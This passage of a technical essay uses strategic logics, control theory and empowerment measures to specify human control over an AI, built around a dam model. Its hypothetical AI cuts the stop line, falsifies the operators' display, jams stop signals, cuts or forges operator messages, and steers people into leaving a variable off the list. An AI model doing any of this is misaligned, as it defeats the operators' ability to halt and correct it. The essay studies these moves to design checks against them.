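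The same rule covers the unlabelled controls. Suppose the console has two unmarked levers, one that halts the dam and one that does nothing. The operator knows that one of them works, but neither works under both possible wirings. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014) calls knowing that there is a strategy *de dicto* knowledge and knowing which one it is *de re* knowledge. Only *de re* knowledge guarantees that someone can act on the strategy. The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X halted requires a lever that works under both wirings, so it is false here, and most people would agree that this operator is not in control.

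If the wrong lever is harmless and there is time for two attempts, the operator can pull the left lever and then the right one. This works only if strategies can use memory. Jamroga and Kurpiewski's strategies depend only on how the present state looks. The console looks the same before and after a failed attempt, so an operator without memory would keep pulling the left lever. The modeller can allow memory, or add a state variable, visible to the operator, that records whether the left lever has been tried.

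A strategy can also be too complicated for people to follow. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses NatATL, a version of ATL that limits people to short ordered lists of rules, such as "If the display shows a fault, press Stop; otherwise wait." A strategy's complexity is the total size of its conditions, and the formula caps it at k.

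Finding a suitable list is the hard part. If there are n symbols for writing conditions and the number of possible actions is a, the number of candidates is bounded by a multiple of n^(k²) × a^k. For ten symbols, two actions and k = 3, that expression equals 8 billion. Aruta and colleagues had a language model propose strategies and a conventional checker certify them, and 92 per cent of the results on their test problems were correct. A certified strategy proves that people have the ability. If the language model finds none, people may still have it, so treating "none found" as a failure is the cautious choice for a designer.

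### Two out of three

Now let the dam have three operators and halt only when at least two of them press Stop in the same step. Later, operator 1 gets the system changed so that it responds to operator 1 alone. While the line is live, the following groups can force a halt:

| Group | Two-out-of-three rule | After operator 1 takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | No | Yes |
| Operator 2, or operator 3 | No | No |
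| Operators 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Operators 2 and 3 | Yes | No |
| All three | Yes | Yes |

The condition "all humans together can stop the AI" is true in both columns. It is true whenever the AI obeys a ruler, since the ruler is one of the humans. A larger group can do everything a smaller group inside it can do, so this condition is the weakest possible and fails only when no group of people can stop the AI.

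The specification should instead list the groups that had the power to begin with:

AG(running → (⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X halted and ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩X halted and ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩X halted))

This fails as soon as operator 1 takes over, because operators 2 and 3 can no longer stop the AI. "Whatever the others do" covers the other people as well as the AI, so the pair must be able to stop the AI even if operator 1 works with it against them, which is the protection needed in the one-ruler case.

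Operator 1 might take power more discreetly by adding a private button that halts the dam and leaving the old rule in place. All three pairs can still force a halt, but operators 2 and 3 can no longer keep the dam running, as they could when a single press by operator 1 did nothing. Adding ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩X not halted to the list detects this loss. In general, if one group can force an outcome, the people outside it cannot force the opposite. A list that includes both powers to force an outcome and powers to prevent it will therefore often reveal when somebody has gained power, even if it mentions only powers that people should keep.

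A list like this also forbids harmless changes, such as an operator retiring, unless the players in the model are offices rather than individuals. Freely chosen delegation is harder to accommodate. *Refining and Delegating Strategic Ability in ATL* (Guelev, 2014) extends the logic so that one player's power can be divided among several new players. For example, the key to a lock can be a separate player, so that somebody else holding the key can open the lock and the owner cannot open it without the key. Suppose operators 2 and 3 lend their stop keys to operator 1. The designer could express fairly directly that this delegation is revocable by requiring ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩F(2 and 3 hold their keys), which means that 2 and 3 can together get their keys back whatever operator 1 and the AI do.

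Guelev also shows that if an outcome is not inevitable, one player's power to force it can always be divided among new players so that every majority of them has it and no smaller group does. A committee can therefore hold any power to stop the system that one person could hold. Listing the groups that have this power soon becomes impractical, because a committee of 101 has about 2 × 10²⁹ different majorities of 51. The modeller can instead use a vote count, if every member has the same powers, or summarise people's power in a number.

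People may also be afraid to use a power they have. Tabatabaei and Jamroga require that a voter under pressure from a coercer can vote either way without the coercer ever learning which. The two-out-of-three stop cannot give operators 2 and 3 this protection from operator 1, because if the dam halts and operator 1 did not press, both of the others must have pressed. With five operators and a threshold of three, an operator 1 who did not press learns only that at least three of the other four did. This leaves five possible combinations, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of uncertainty by the measure in Tabatabaei and Jamroga's logic. A designer could set a minimum for this uncertainty.

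### Agreeing and communicating

The formula ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩X halted means that the AI would stop if operators 2 and 3 both pressed, but it does not guarantee that they would manage to press together. As Guelev notes, in ATL we can naturally treat a group as a single agent with the combined powers of its members. Real people have to notice that something is wrong, agree on what to do, and then do it in time.

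The operators may not want the same thing. Chin and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot simply change its members' goals the way a person can change their own sub-goals. It is in control only if its members' goals are sufficiently aligned where they affect each other. They also describe a trade-off between alignment and freedom to respond. Strict instructions would make the operators more likely to press together, but less able to deal with a fault the instructions don't cover.

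Operators who want the same thing still have to share what they know. Suppose a fault appears only on operator 2's screen. Operators 2 and 3 together have enough information to stop the AI, but operator 3 alone does not. *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (2010) assumes that group members can communicate, so their strategies can depend on their combined knowledge.

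An AI that runs the telephones and email can make this assumption false without touching a stop button. The modeller should therefore treat the operators' communication link, like the stop line, as a variable that the AI's moves can change. The model should also include a step in which the operators exchange messages before they press. Then, in a state where the AI has cut the link, operator 3 cannot respond to a fault that only operator 2 can see.

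An AI could also leave the link working but make the operators unsure of each other. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) describes a card game in which a player can help her side by telling one player about a card. This is a good move only if another player knows her strategy and can work out from the move what else she holds. She also has to know that this other player knows her strategy.

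Operators at the dam would face a similar problem if a lone press locked the console for an hour. Operators 2 and 3 should then each press only if the other will too, and one forged "false alarm, ignore" message might stop both of them. The formula ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩X halted would still be true, because the two presses would still work. A better design would let each press count for an hour and attach no penalty to it. The operators would no longer have to press at the same moment, although each would still need a reason to press.

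### One plan, or an answer to each plan

Suppose the stop signal travels on one of two radio channels, and the AI can jam one channel in each step. The operator and the AI choose at the same time. The operator has no plan that guarantees a halt, because for any fixed plan, some possible AI jams the channel the operator uses every time. The AI also has no plan that guarantees the dam keeps running, because for any fixed pattern of jamming, some possible operator uses the other channel.

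Alur and colleagues use a game like this to show that "these players can force the outcome" is a stronger claim than "the other players cannot prevent it". The two claims are equivalent when players take turns, but may not be when they move at the same time. A safety case that proves only that an AI cannot guarantee to block a stop therefore has not proved that people can force one.

The difference is the order of two quantifiers. Let x be the operator's strategy and y the AI's:

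- **One plan against every AI plan:** there is an x such that, for every y, the dam halts.
- **An answer to each AI plan:** for every y, there is an x such that the dam halts.

In the radio example, the first is false and the second is true. ATL can express both when there are only two players. *Strategy logic* makes the order explicit for any number of players by treating strategies as variables and assigning them to players. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced it for two players who take turns, and *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) extended it to many players who move at once.

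With this logic, a designer can require that the operator on duty has a plan x such that, for every AI plan z, a supervisor has a plan y that keeps the valley dry. The operator must commit to x in advance, while the supervisor can choose y in response to the AI's plan. The designer can also give two operators the same variable, so that both must follow one printed procedure.

Having an answer to each AI plan is useful only if people find out what the plan is. *Intelligence in Strategic Games* (2019) studies what a group can achieve when it has advance information about its opponents' moves. In its wartime example, British commanders who receive a report on the Germans' move have a way to save a convoy, and know that they have one, but do not know what it is. The Russians laid mines and presumably know where the mines are. So even an accurate report on the opponent may be no use without facts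 that somebody else holds. At the dam, a monitor showing which channel the AI was about to jam would let the operator get through, but the operator's power to stop the AI would then depend on the monitor.

People do not always need to know the AI's whole plan. Mogavero and colleagues prove that for formulas with a single goal, the answering strategy needs to depend only on the choices other strategies prescribe in the history that actually unfolds, which people can learn by watching the AI's behaviour. In the full logic, it may also need to depend on what those strategies prescribe in histories that never occur, which people cannot learn by watching.

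The operator in the radio example can also toss a coin. If the AI cannot predict the coin, each attempt gets through with probability one half, whatever the AI does. Over ten attempts, the operator succeeds with probability 1 − 1/1024, or about 99.9 per cent. But ATL's strategies do not use chance, so ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F halted remains false.

### What checking costs

The cost of checking one of these conditions depends mainly on what the players can see and remember.

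| Logic | What it adds | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, full information | Who can force a goal | Proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula |
| ATL, partial information, no memory | Only strategies that people can carry out on what they see | Δ₂ᴾ-complete in the size of the model |
| NatATL, no memory | Only short lists of rules | Polynomial in the size of the model for a fixed limit k; Δ₂ᴾ-complete if k can vary |
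| ATL, partial information, full memory | Learning from past observations | Exponential for one person at a time; undecidable for groups |
| ATL\* | Goals that combine several temporal conditions | Doubly exponential |
| Strategy logic | The order of plans, and shared plans | Polynomial in the model, but non-elementary in the formula |

Δ₂ᴾ-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. "Non-elementary" means that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the computation needed as formulas grow. In strategy logic, the computation needed grows with each alternation between "there is a plan" and "for every plan". Mogavero and colleagues prove that formulas with a single goal are no harder than those of ATL\*.

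Even the cheapest entry is less cheap than it looks, because the number of states is usually exponential in the number of variables. Thirty on/off switches give more than a billion states. A concurrent game also needs a transition for every combination of moves, and twenty operators with two moves each produce more than a million combinations per state before the AI has moved. (Water levels that vary continuously need different methods.)

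Alur and colleagues reported that determining what a group can achieve is undecidable when its members have partial information, meaning that no program can give the right answer in every case. They credited an unpublished proof by Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) supplied a formal proof by building games that simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A program that could always determine what the players can achieve could also determine whether any computation ever stops, which no program can do.

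The problem becomes decidable again if the group's members can pool their knowledge, as the 2010 work on communicating coalitions assumes. *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall* (2018) finds that it is also decidable when the players' observations form a hierarchy, as in a control room where the supervisor sees everything on the operator's screen and more. What each screen shows can therefore affect whether anyone can verify that the group is able to force a stop.

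Designers can often avoid the harder logics. A condition of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p concerns only the next move, so memory doesn't matter. This part of ATL is equivalent to Marc Pauly's coalition logic, and it is enough for the two-out-of-three condition once AG is added to require that the powers persist. However, this part cannot describe a stop that takes several steps, or a lever that the operator has to find by trial and error.

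### Success against every AI move

ATL requires a group to succeed whatever the AI does, which in practice means whatever the model allows the AI to do. This requirement is reasonable for a narrow physical channel, even if the AI is far more capable than people. For example, if an AI can only send a relay a signal or leave it alone, greater intelligence doesn't give it any other way to act on the relay.

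The requirement is harder to justify for wider goals. An AI with far greater abilities might break into systems that its designers thought were secure, or pay people to act for it. If the modeller includes every such move, there may be no goal that any group of people can force, and the specification will then reject harmless AIs as well as dangerous ones. If the modeller fails to imagine some of these moves and leaves them out, the AI passes because of the omission. People have never been able to guarantee outcomes against storms or other people, and Chin and colleagues argue that nobody ever has absolute control, partly because no system can counter every disturbance its surroundings might produce.

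One way to relax the requirement is to state an assumption about the AI. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) uses strategies that have to succeed only against opponents who respect a written assumption. If we assume that the AI never cuts the stop line, the operator can always halt the dam from NORMAL. Someone must then prove the assumption separately, either from the hardware or from the AI's policy. Because the assumption appears in the specification, critics can challenge it, whereas they might never have noticed if the modeller had left the move out.

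De Giacomo and colleagues also use *best-effort* strategies. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy does at least as well against every permitted opponent and better against some. Such a strategy always exists, so requiring one is useless as a condition on control. In CUT, every strategy for getting the dam halted is best-effort, because the AI could make any of them succeed or fail. The idea is more useful for judging the operator. Someone who waits in FAULT, with the warning on the display, has not made a best effort to prevent a flood, because pressing Stop would have prevented it for certain. Jamroga and Kurpiewski likewise search for "pretty good" strategies when no winning one exists or can be found. These could improve an operator's manual, but they don't guarantee the outcome.

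*Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, 2023) replaces pass and fail with five grades. A group may be able to ensure that a condition holds always, from some point on, infinitely often, at least once, or not at all. The logic is meant to ensure that a small violation of an assumption leads to only a small violation of the goal, and checking it is in the same complexity class as checking ordinary ATL. If an AI cuts the stop line every morning and a crew can always mend it by noon, the crew can ensure that the line is live infinitely often. But the higher grade "from some point on" also covers a line that stays dead for a century and then works permanently. Like the CTL conditions on recoverability, the grades are unreliable where harm can happen faster than a repair.

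Allowing a small probability of failure is often a better compromise. The operator who tosses a coin has a 99.9 per cent chance of halting the dam within ten steps whatever the AI plans, provided the AI cannot predict the coin. This condition still makes no assumption about what the AI wants or how well it plans, but it does assume that the AI can jam only one channel at a time. If that assumption is false, the radio should be changed, and the formula can stay the same.

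## Keeping important variables within human reach

Operators who can force the dam to halt may still have no say over how high the water stands. ATL can express a goal for the level once somebody has named one, but control engineers start with the named quantities and ask whether an input can steer them. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, give the standard definition: a system is controllable if an input can drive it from any initial state to any desired final state in finite time. (The word has a looser sense in AI safety. In *Position* (2026), it means that people can halt, constrain or redirect an AI, which is closer to the stop conditions.)

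### Kalman's rank condition

Let x₁ be the water level, measured from its target, and x₂ the net inflow, which is the water arriving in each step minus the water released. The level rises by the net inflow, which stays the same unless someone changes it. The next state is Ax + Bu, where u is the human input, B specifies which variable the input acts on, and A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]].

Rudolf Kalman's test uses a matrix made by placing B, AB, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side, where n is the number of variables. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent.

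An operator who works the gates changes the inflow, so B = (0, 1) and AB = (1, 1). The rank is 2. Starting from zero, the operator can reach any level a and any inflow b in two steps, by choosing u = a and then u = b − a. If the operator has only a pump, which adds or removes water directly, then B = (1, 0) and AB = (1, 0). The rank is 1, and the operator cannot affect the inflow.

Failing the test is not necessarily a disaster. With a strong enough pump, the operator can hold the level steady indefinitely by pumping out exactly what comes in. The test requires power over every variable, which may be more than anyone needs.

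The rank test also doesn't account for the size of the inputs. To raise the level by 10 in two steps and leave the inflow at zero, the operator needs inputs of 10 and −10. If the gates can change the inflow by at most 1 per step, the same change takes seven steps. In other cases, no amount of time is enough. Suppose a leak of size x doubles in each step and a crew can reduce it by at most 1, so that x′ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1. The rank is full, but a leak of 1.5 grows to at least 2 and then to at least 3. For limited inputs, Bouvier and Ornik (2022) therefore use a stricter test in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, which adds conditions on the system's own drift.

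The counterpart of controllability is observability, which means that the state can be determined from the measurements. A level gauge is enough in this model, because the difference between two successive readings gives the inflow. The level can't be determined from a flow meter alone. Both conclusions assume that the instrument's readings are accurate, so a dam with a falsified display can still count as controllable and observable.

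### An opponent with its own levers

Kalman's condition has no opponent in it. Take a single quantity that people and an AI can both push:

x′ = x + u + w, with human effort |u| ≤ 1 and AI effort |w| ≤ 2.

The rank is full, but the AI can still drive x out of the range [−1, 1] in two steps, and people can't prevent it. If x starts at 0 and the AI pushes by 2, the best human reply leaves x at 1. After a second push and reply, x is at 2. A specification that required only full rank would wrongly certify that people control x.

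Bouvier and Ornik motivate their work with an incident on the International Space Station. A software failure made the thrusters of a newly docked module, Nauka, misfire, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters counteracted them until Nauka ran out of fuel. In Bouvier and Ornik's model, some of a system's actuators start producing arbitrary inputs anywhere in their normal range, and the system is *resilient* if the remaining actuators can still bring it to any target. *Graph-Based Controller Synthesis for Safety-Constrained, Resilient Systems* (2018) includes hostile takeover among the causes of a loss of control over actuators, and treats safe control as a winning strategy in a game.

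The key step is to work out how much control people have left after cancelling the worst the opponent can do. In the example, people have an effort of ½ left in either direction if the AI's maximum effort is ½, and nothing left if it is 2. By a theorem of Otomar Hájek's, which Bouvier and Ornik build on, people can bring the state to zero against every opposing input exactly when they could do it unopposed using only the control they have left.

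Even a resilient system is slower after an AI takes over one of its levers. Suppose people normally command both levers, with strengths 1 and ½, and can move x by 3 units in two steps. If an AI takes over the weaker lever and pushes against them, the same move takes six steps. Bouvier and Ornik call the worst-case ratio of the normal time to the slower time quantitative resilience, and here it is one third. A specification could set a minimum for this ratio, which would suit a dam where floods develop at a known speed.

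The analysis assumes that sensors report in real time what every actuator is doing, including the faulty ones. This assumption is reasonable for a stuck thruster, but an AI that has taken over an actuator may also have taken over its sensor.

### Viability kernels and reachability games

For many purposes, people only need to keep a variable within limits, such as a water level between two marks, rather than reach every possible value. The *viability kernel* of a set of acceptable states is the largest set of starting points from which a controller can keep the system acceptable indefinitely. When an opponent also acts on the system, the corresponding set is the *discriminating kernel*, which *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) defines as the states from which the controller can respond to any disturbance and keep the system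 within bounds.

Suppose the acceptable water levels run from −10 to 10, and the operator can change the inflow by at most 1 per step. If the level is 0 and the inflow is 4, the level rises by 4, 3, 2 and 1 as the operator reduces the inflow, and stops at exactly 10. If the level starts at 1 with the same inflow, it reaches 11. That starting state is therefore outside the kernel, even though the water is far below the upper limit and the gates work perfectly. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that is still clear of an obstacle but already too fast to brake in time.

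Now let the AI push the inflow too. The operator sees each push before answering it.

| AI's largest push per step | Effort the operator has left | Highest safe inflow at level 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| ½ | ½ | about 2.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| More than 1 | None | No state is safe |

The resulting specification is AG(the state is in the human kernel), which requires that people could always take over in time and keep the chosen variables within bounds, whatever the AI did. It is a state predicate in the wide sense. It allows an operator to delegate the gates to the AI, because it doesn't require people to be steering at the moment.

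A verifier can compute the kernel by starting with all the acceptable states and removing those from which the AI can force the system out of the set. It repeats this on the smaller set until no more states are removed. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) uses a recursion of this kind that starts slightly inside the limits, to allow for movement between time steps.

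In the six-state dam, every state except FLOODED is acceptable. The first round removes CUT, and the next removes nothing, because the operator can halt the dam from every remaining running state. An AI that moves to CUT therefore violates the specification at once, however well it runs the dam afterwards. But FALSE stays in the kernel, because the computation assumes that the operator knows the true state.

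As with the jammed radio channels, it matters whether people see the AI's move before choosing their own. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) distinguishes the discriminating kernel, in which the controller sees the opponent's current move, from the *leadership kernel*, in which it does not. Suppose people and the AI can each push x by at most 1, and x has to stay in [−½, ½]. People who see the AI's push can cancel it every time. If they have to commit first, the AI can shift x by 1 in either direction. Those two results are 2 apart, so at least one falls outside the allowed range, and the leadership kernel is empty. For a fast AI and a slow human crew, the leadership kernel is the safer one to require.

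A kernel can also be used to measure how close people are to losing control. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) assigns each state a value, which is the safety margin that results when the controller maximizes it and the disturbance minimizes it. The kernel contains the states whose value is zero or more. At level 0 with an inflow of 3 and no AI interference, the water peaks at 6, so the margin is 4. The policy that best preserves the margin never lets the system move closer to the boundary, which is often too restrictive. A designer might instead let the AI run the gates freely and have people override it only when the next step could take the system out of the kernel.

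Exact kernels are hard to compute. Kresse and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous quantities with discrete switches. Engineers usually approximate kernels by dividing the state space into a grid, but *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a grid computation may label unsafe states safe. For a specification of human control, the approximation should err only by leaving out states that people could have handled. Kresse and colleagues avoid computing the whole set of lost states. When verification of a controller fails, their procedure searches backwards for an earlier action that would have avoided the failure and changes the controller only there. If it finds none, it returns "unknown", because failing to certify a controller doesn't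 show that the controller is unsafe.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies the same mathematics to guardrails for AI agents, but defines the safe set over the AI's own internal representation of the world. This may be practical where nobody has a better model. It is a weak basis for human control, because the guardrail can protect only the variables that the AI represents accurately, and because the guardrail, rather than a person, does the steering.

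### Events that people cannot block

Some important things are events, such as a machine starting or breaking down, rather than levels or flows. In the 1980s Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed *supervisory control* for systems that change through separate events of this kind. They divided the events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can block, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. A supervisor can enforce a rule about which histories are permitted only if every uncontrollable event that could follow a permitted history produces another permitted history.

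Suppose engineers fit the dam with a lock that can block any gate movement that would flood the valley, but only while the stop line is live. The supervisor can then prevent a flood in FAULT and FALSE but not in CUT, so CUT has to be forbidden. If "the AI cuts the line" is an uncontrollable event, NORMAL has to be forbidden as well, and the dam can never start. If the engineers seal the line so that people can block the cut, the supervisor only needs to block the cut in NORMAL and gate movements that would flood the valley in FAULT and FALSE. Ramadge and Wonham showed that there is always a single least restrictive way to enforce a rule of this kind, though it may permit nothing, so the AI can keep every freedom that doesn't endanger the rule.

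The theory requires modellers to state which of the AI's moves people can prevent. However, its supervisor can only block events, not cause them. It can stop an AI from opening the gates at the wrong time, but it can't open them in a storm if the AI does nothing.

A modelled supervisor can also exploit information that a real one would not have. Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2021), in *Controller Synthesis for Hyperproperties*, specify a trusted third party that helps two people exchange a message and receipts for it. Their formula allows a solution in which the third party issues the receipts after a message it never saw, because the model lets it act on the full state. They rule this out by requiring uniform behaviour, as in ATL with partial information. A modelled human supervisor needs the same restriction.

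### When only the wiring is known

Nobody can write down the matrix A for a national food system, but people may still know which parts affect which others. C.-T. Lin's 1974 theory of *structural controllability* requires only that knowledge. Lin proved that a linear network is structurally controllable if and only if it contains neither an *inaccessible* node, which no path from any input reaches, nor a *dilation*, a group of nodes that take their direct influences from a smaller group. A structurally controllable network is controllable for almost all strengths of its links.

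The operator with only a pump has the first defect, because no arrow leads from the level to the inflow. An operator has the second defect if they send one signal to a dispatcher, who passes it on to two gates. The gates always move in a fixed proportion, so the operator can't open one and close the other. Adding a direct line to either gate solves the problem.

In 2011 Liu, Slotine and Barabási showed how to count the separate inputs that full control requires. They select the largest possible set of links in which no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Each node without a selected link ending at it needs its own input. If every node has such a link, one input is enough. A dispatcher and its 100 gates together make 101 nodes, and only one link can be selected. That leaves 100 nodes without one, so full control requires 100 inputs.

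An AI could therefore weaken human control while leaving everyone with some influence. If 100 operators each controlled a separate gate, and a new system combines their orders into one signal sent through an AI scheduler, every gate still responds to people, but people can no longer set the gates independently. A stop condition would not detect this change.

The count depends on modelling choices, however. If each node also influences its own future, and the strengths of these self-influences are independent, one input signal can make a linear network of any size controllable. Liu and Barabási reply that real strengths are often not independent. When all the self-influences are identical, as in a set of reservoirs that each keep their water, the count is the same as if there were none. Like Kalman's condition, structural controllability also ignores how much effort control takes and whether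 an opponent is resisting. It is useful for finding parts of a system that people can't reach, but not for proving that they could keep control of the rest against an AI.

### How much response capacity people need

W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a lower limit on any controller's capacity. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) writes it as V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R), where V(E) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E′) is the variety left in the outcome. Variety is measured in bits if it is defined as the logarithm of the number of possibilities.

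Suppose the dam can suffer 16 kinds of disturbance, each needing a different correction, and the crew has four corrections available. The disturbances have 4 bits of variety and the responses have 2, so at least 2 bits remain, which means at least four different outcomes where the crew wanted one. To hold the outcome fixed, they need 16 responses. Halting takes only one response for all 16 disturbances, so a stop button can be simple, but a working one is poor evidence that people could run the dam themselves.

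*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* points out that a controller also fails if it can't receive and send corrections fast enough, however good its decisions are. A crew that knows all 16 corrections but takes an hour to diagnose each fault can't keep up with a system that produces a new one every minute. In a simpler example from Chin and colleagues, a guard passes each entrance of a building every three minutes, which gives an intruder two and a half minutes unobserved.

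They also separate *intrinsic* variety, what a system can do, from *effective* variety, what it will do in practice. A heater whose owner never lets it run at full power may fail in a blizzard it could have handled. The kernel calculation uses intrinsic variety, since it assumes that people will always make the best available response. A cautious modeller would instead use the responses that crews produce in drills.

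Those drills should take place without the AI's help, because the specification concerns an AI that may withhold it. Chin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57 per cent of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73 per cent. The financial company Klarna cut its staff after giving two-thirds of its customer-service chats to AI, then decided it had gone too far and began hiring again. Hiring can restore a single firm's capacity, but a whole society may have nobody left to hire.

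### Choosing the key variables

All these methods take the list of variables as given. For a society, a modeller could include food (days in store), energy (spare generating capacity), communications (the share of messages that people can send without an AI relaying them) and the computing power available to AI (processor-hours). Chin and colleagues suggest studying seven domains in which control may matter most: technology, politics, law, state finances, markets, science and morals. These are broader, but it is hard to set upper and lower marks for morals.

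A variable missing from the list gets no protection, so an AI, or a government under pressure, can keep every listed variable within bounds by depleting an unlisted one. Chin and colleagues' example of a farmer who eats the whole grain store in a famine fits this pattern. The store keeps the food supply steady until it is empty, and then the farmer has nothing to sow.

The most damaging variable to omit may be people's own capacity to respond. In the model x′ = x + u + w, let the AI's effort be at most ½ and people's effort at most c, where c is 1 today. People can hold x in place, and if the modeller treats c as a constant, the proof holds indefinitely. But if skills and staffing decline by 5 per cent a year, c falls below ½ in the fourteenth year and the kernel becomes empty, even if x has never moved. The modeller can detect this slow erosion only if the specification includes c as a variable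 with its own lower limit.

Computing power belongs on the list because it helps determine how large w can become. Communications belong there because people who can't communicate can't combine their efforts, so the u available to them is smaller than the model assumes.

A long list of variables also causes problems, because people have to divide their effort among them. Suppose food and energy each follow the same equation, the AI can push each by up to 1, and people have a total effort of 1 to divide between the two. People can hold either variable if they ignore the other, but they can't hold both if the AI pushes both. Proving separately that each variable can be held would therefore overstate people's control. The verifier has to check the variables together, and each added variable can shrink the kernel or empty it. Somebody then has to decide whether to relax a limit, drop a variable,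 build up human capacity or restrict the AI.

That decision is political, because an engineer who sets the reservoir's two marks also settles the dispute between the farmers and the town. Chin and colleagues cite the Sustainable Development Goals as an example of humanity setting goals collectively, and argue that the slowness of such processes may be an advantage. Banking offers a narrower precedent, in which international regulators require more capital from banks as they become more systemically important, and deliberately keep the top category empty to deter further concentration. A comparable variable for AI would be dependence on a few suppliers. By late 2025, three companies provided an estimated 88 per cent of the language-model services that businesses bought.

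Fixed limits also lock in what people want today. People may one day want the reservoir drained, so the specification should include targets that they can reach as well as limits that they can hold. General measures of a person's options, such as empowerment, are meant to avoid naming the targets. Whoever does name them will probably rely on AI advice about what matters, and an AI that wanted more power would only need to persuade them to leave out the variable it meant to use.

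## Measuring how many options a person has

Economists and AI researchers have looked for ways to measure a person's options without listing targets in advance. These measures give each state a number for how much the person could bring about from there, whatever they turn out to want. A specification can then require that number to stay above a minimum.

### Counting choices

The simplest measure is the number of options a person has. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that anyone who accepts three plausible rules for comparing sets of options has to count them:

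- All sets with a single option give the same freedom.
- Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

For any four different options a, b, c and d, the sets {a} and {c} count as equal, and adding b to both makes {a, b} equal to {b, c}. The sets {b} and {d} also count as equal, and adding c to both makes {b, c} equal to {c, d}. So {a, b} equals {c, d}, even if a and b are careers while c and d are brands of soap. The same steps work for larger sets.

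The obvious objection to counting options is that trivial ones count as much as important ones. Suppose the dam's operator has eleven options: halt the AI, or leave it running with the display in any of ten colour schemes. If the AI cuts the stop line and adds two colour schemes, the operator has twelve options but can no longer halt it. Pattanaik and Xu called the counting principle naive, and *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* notes that they criticised it themselves. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) attributes a "profound arbitrariness" to it.

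Economists more often value a set of options by the best one in it. Foster's example is Jill, a graduate who most wants to be a civil engineer. By this standard, she is equally well off whether engineering is the only career open to her or one of many. An operator who is happy for the dam to run would score the same whether or not the stop line works. Unlike counting, this approach takes account of what people want, but it gives no weight to options they don't currently want.

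### Empowerment

Counting also assumes that every choice reliably produces its outcome. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, dropped this assumption by treating an agent's actions as messages sent into the future. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information that the actions can carry into a later state:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action taken in state s, S′ is the later state, and I(A; S′) is their mutual information, the average number of bits that observing S′ reveals about A. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) for choosing the action. If the actions change nothing, empowerment is zero. If they can reliably produce any of N distinct outcomes, it is log₂ N bits, so a choice between two outcomes gives 1 bit.

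Noise reduces this capacity. If each choice has a 10 per cent chance of turning into the other, the capacity is 1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.53 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, compares the measure to controllability and observability combined. Unlike a matrix rank, the measure can take any value from zero upwards, so an unreliable lever can count partially.

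For the dam, suppose that the AI stays where it is and look one step ahead. In NORMAL, FAULT and FALSE, Stop leads to HALTED and Wait leaves the state unchanged, so the operator has 1 bit. In CUT both choices lead to CUT, and in HALTED both lead to HALTED, so both states score 0. A threshold of 1 bit therefore detects the dead stop line but misses the falsified display, and it treats a used stop like a dead line. The last problem has the same remedy as before, which is to apply the condition only while the dam is running:

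AG(running → E ≥ 1)

This formula does not measure whether the outcomes are good. If the AI in FAULT will flood the valley unless the operator stops it, the operator still has 1 bit, because they can choose between a halted dam and a flood. The operator with an indispensable AI also has 1 bit, however much harm a halt would do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not of actual reward.

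The AI's policy is part of the channel, so this measure shares a flaw with obedience. If an AI cuts the line but halts itself whenever the operator presses, the operator still has 1 bit in CUT. A verifier can avoid this by taking the lowest capacity over everything the AI could do. CUT then scores 0, while the other three running states still score 1 bit because Stop always leads to HALTED there and Wait never does. For a single button, this worst-case version is equivalent to the stop condition, and it adds something new only when people have many levers or unreliable ones.

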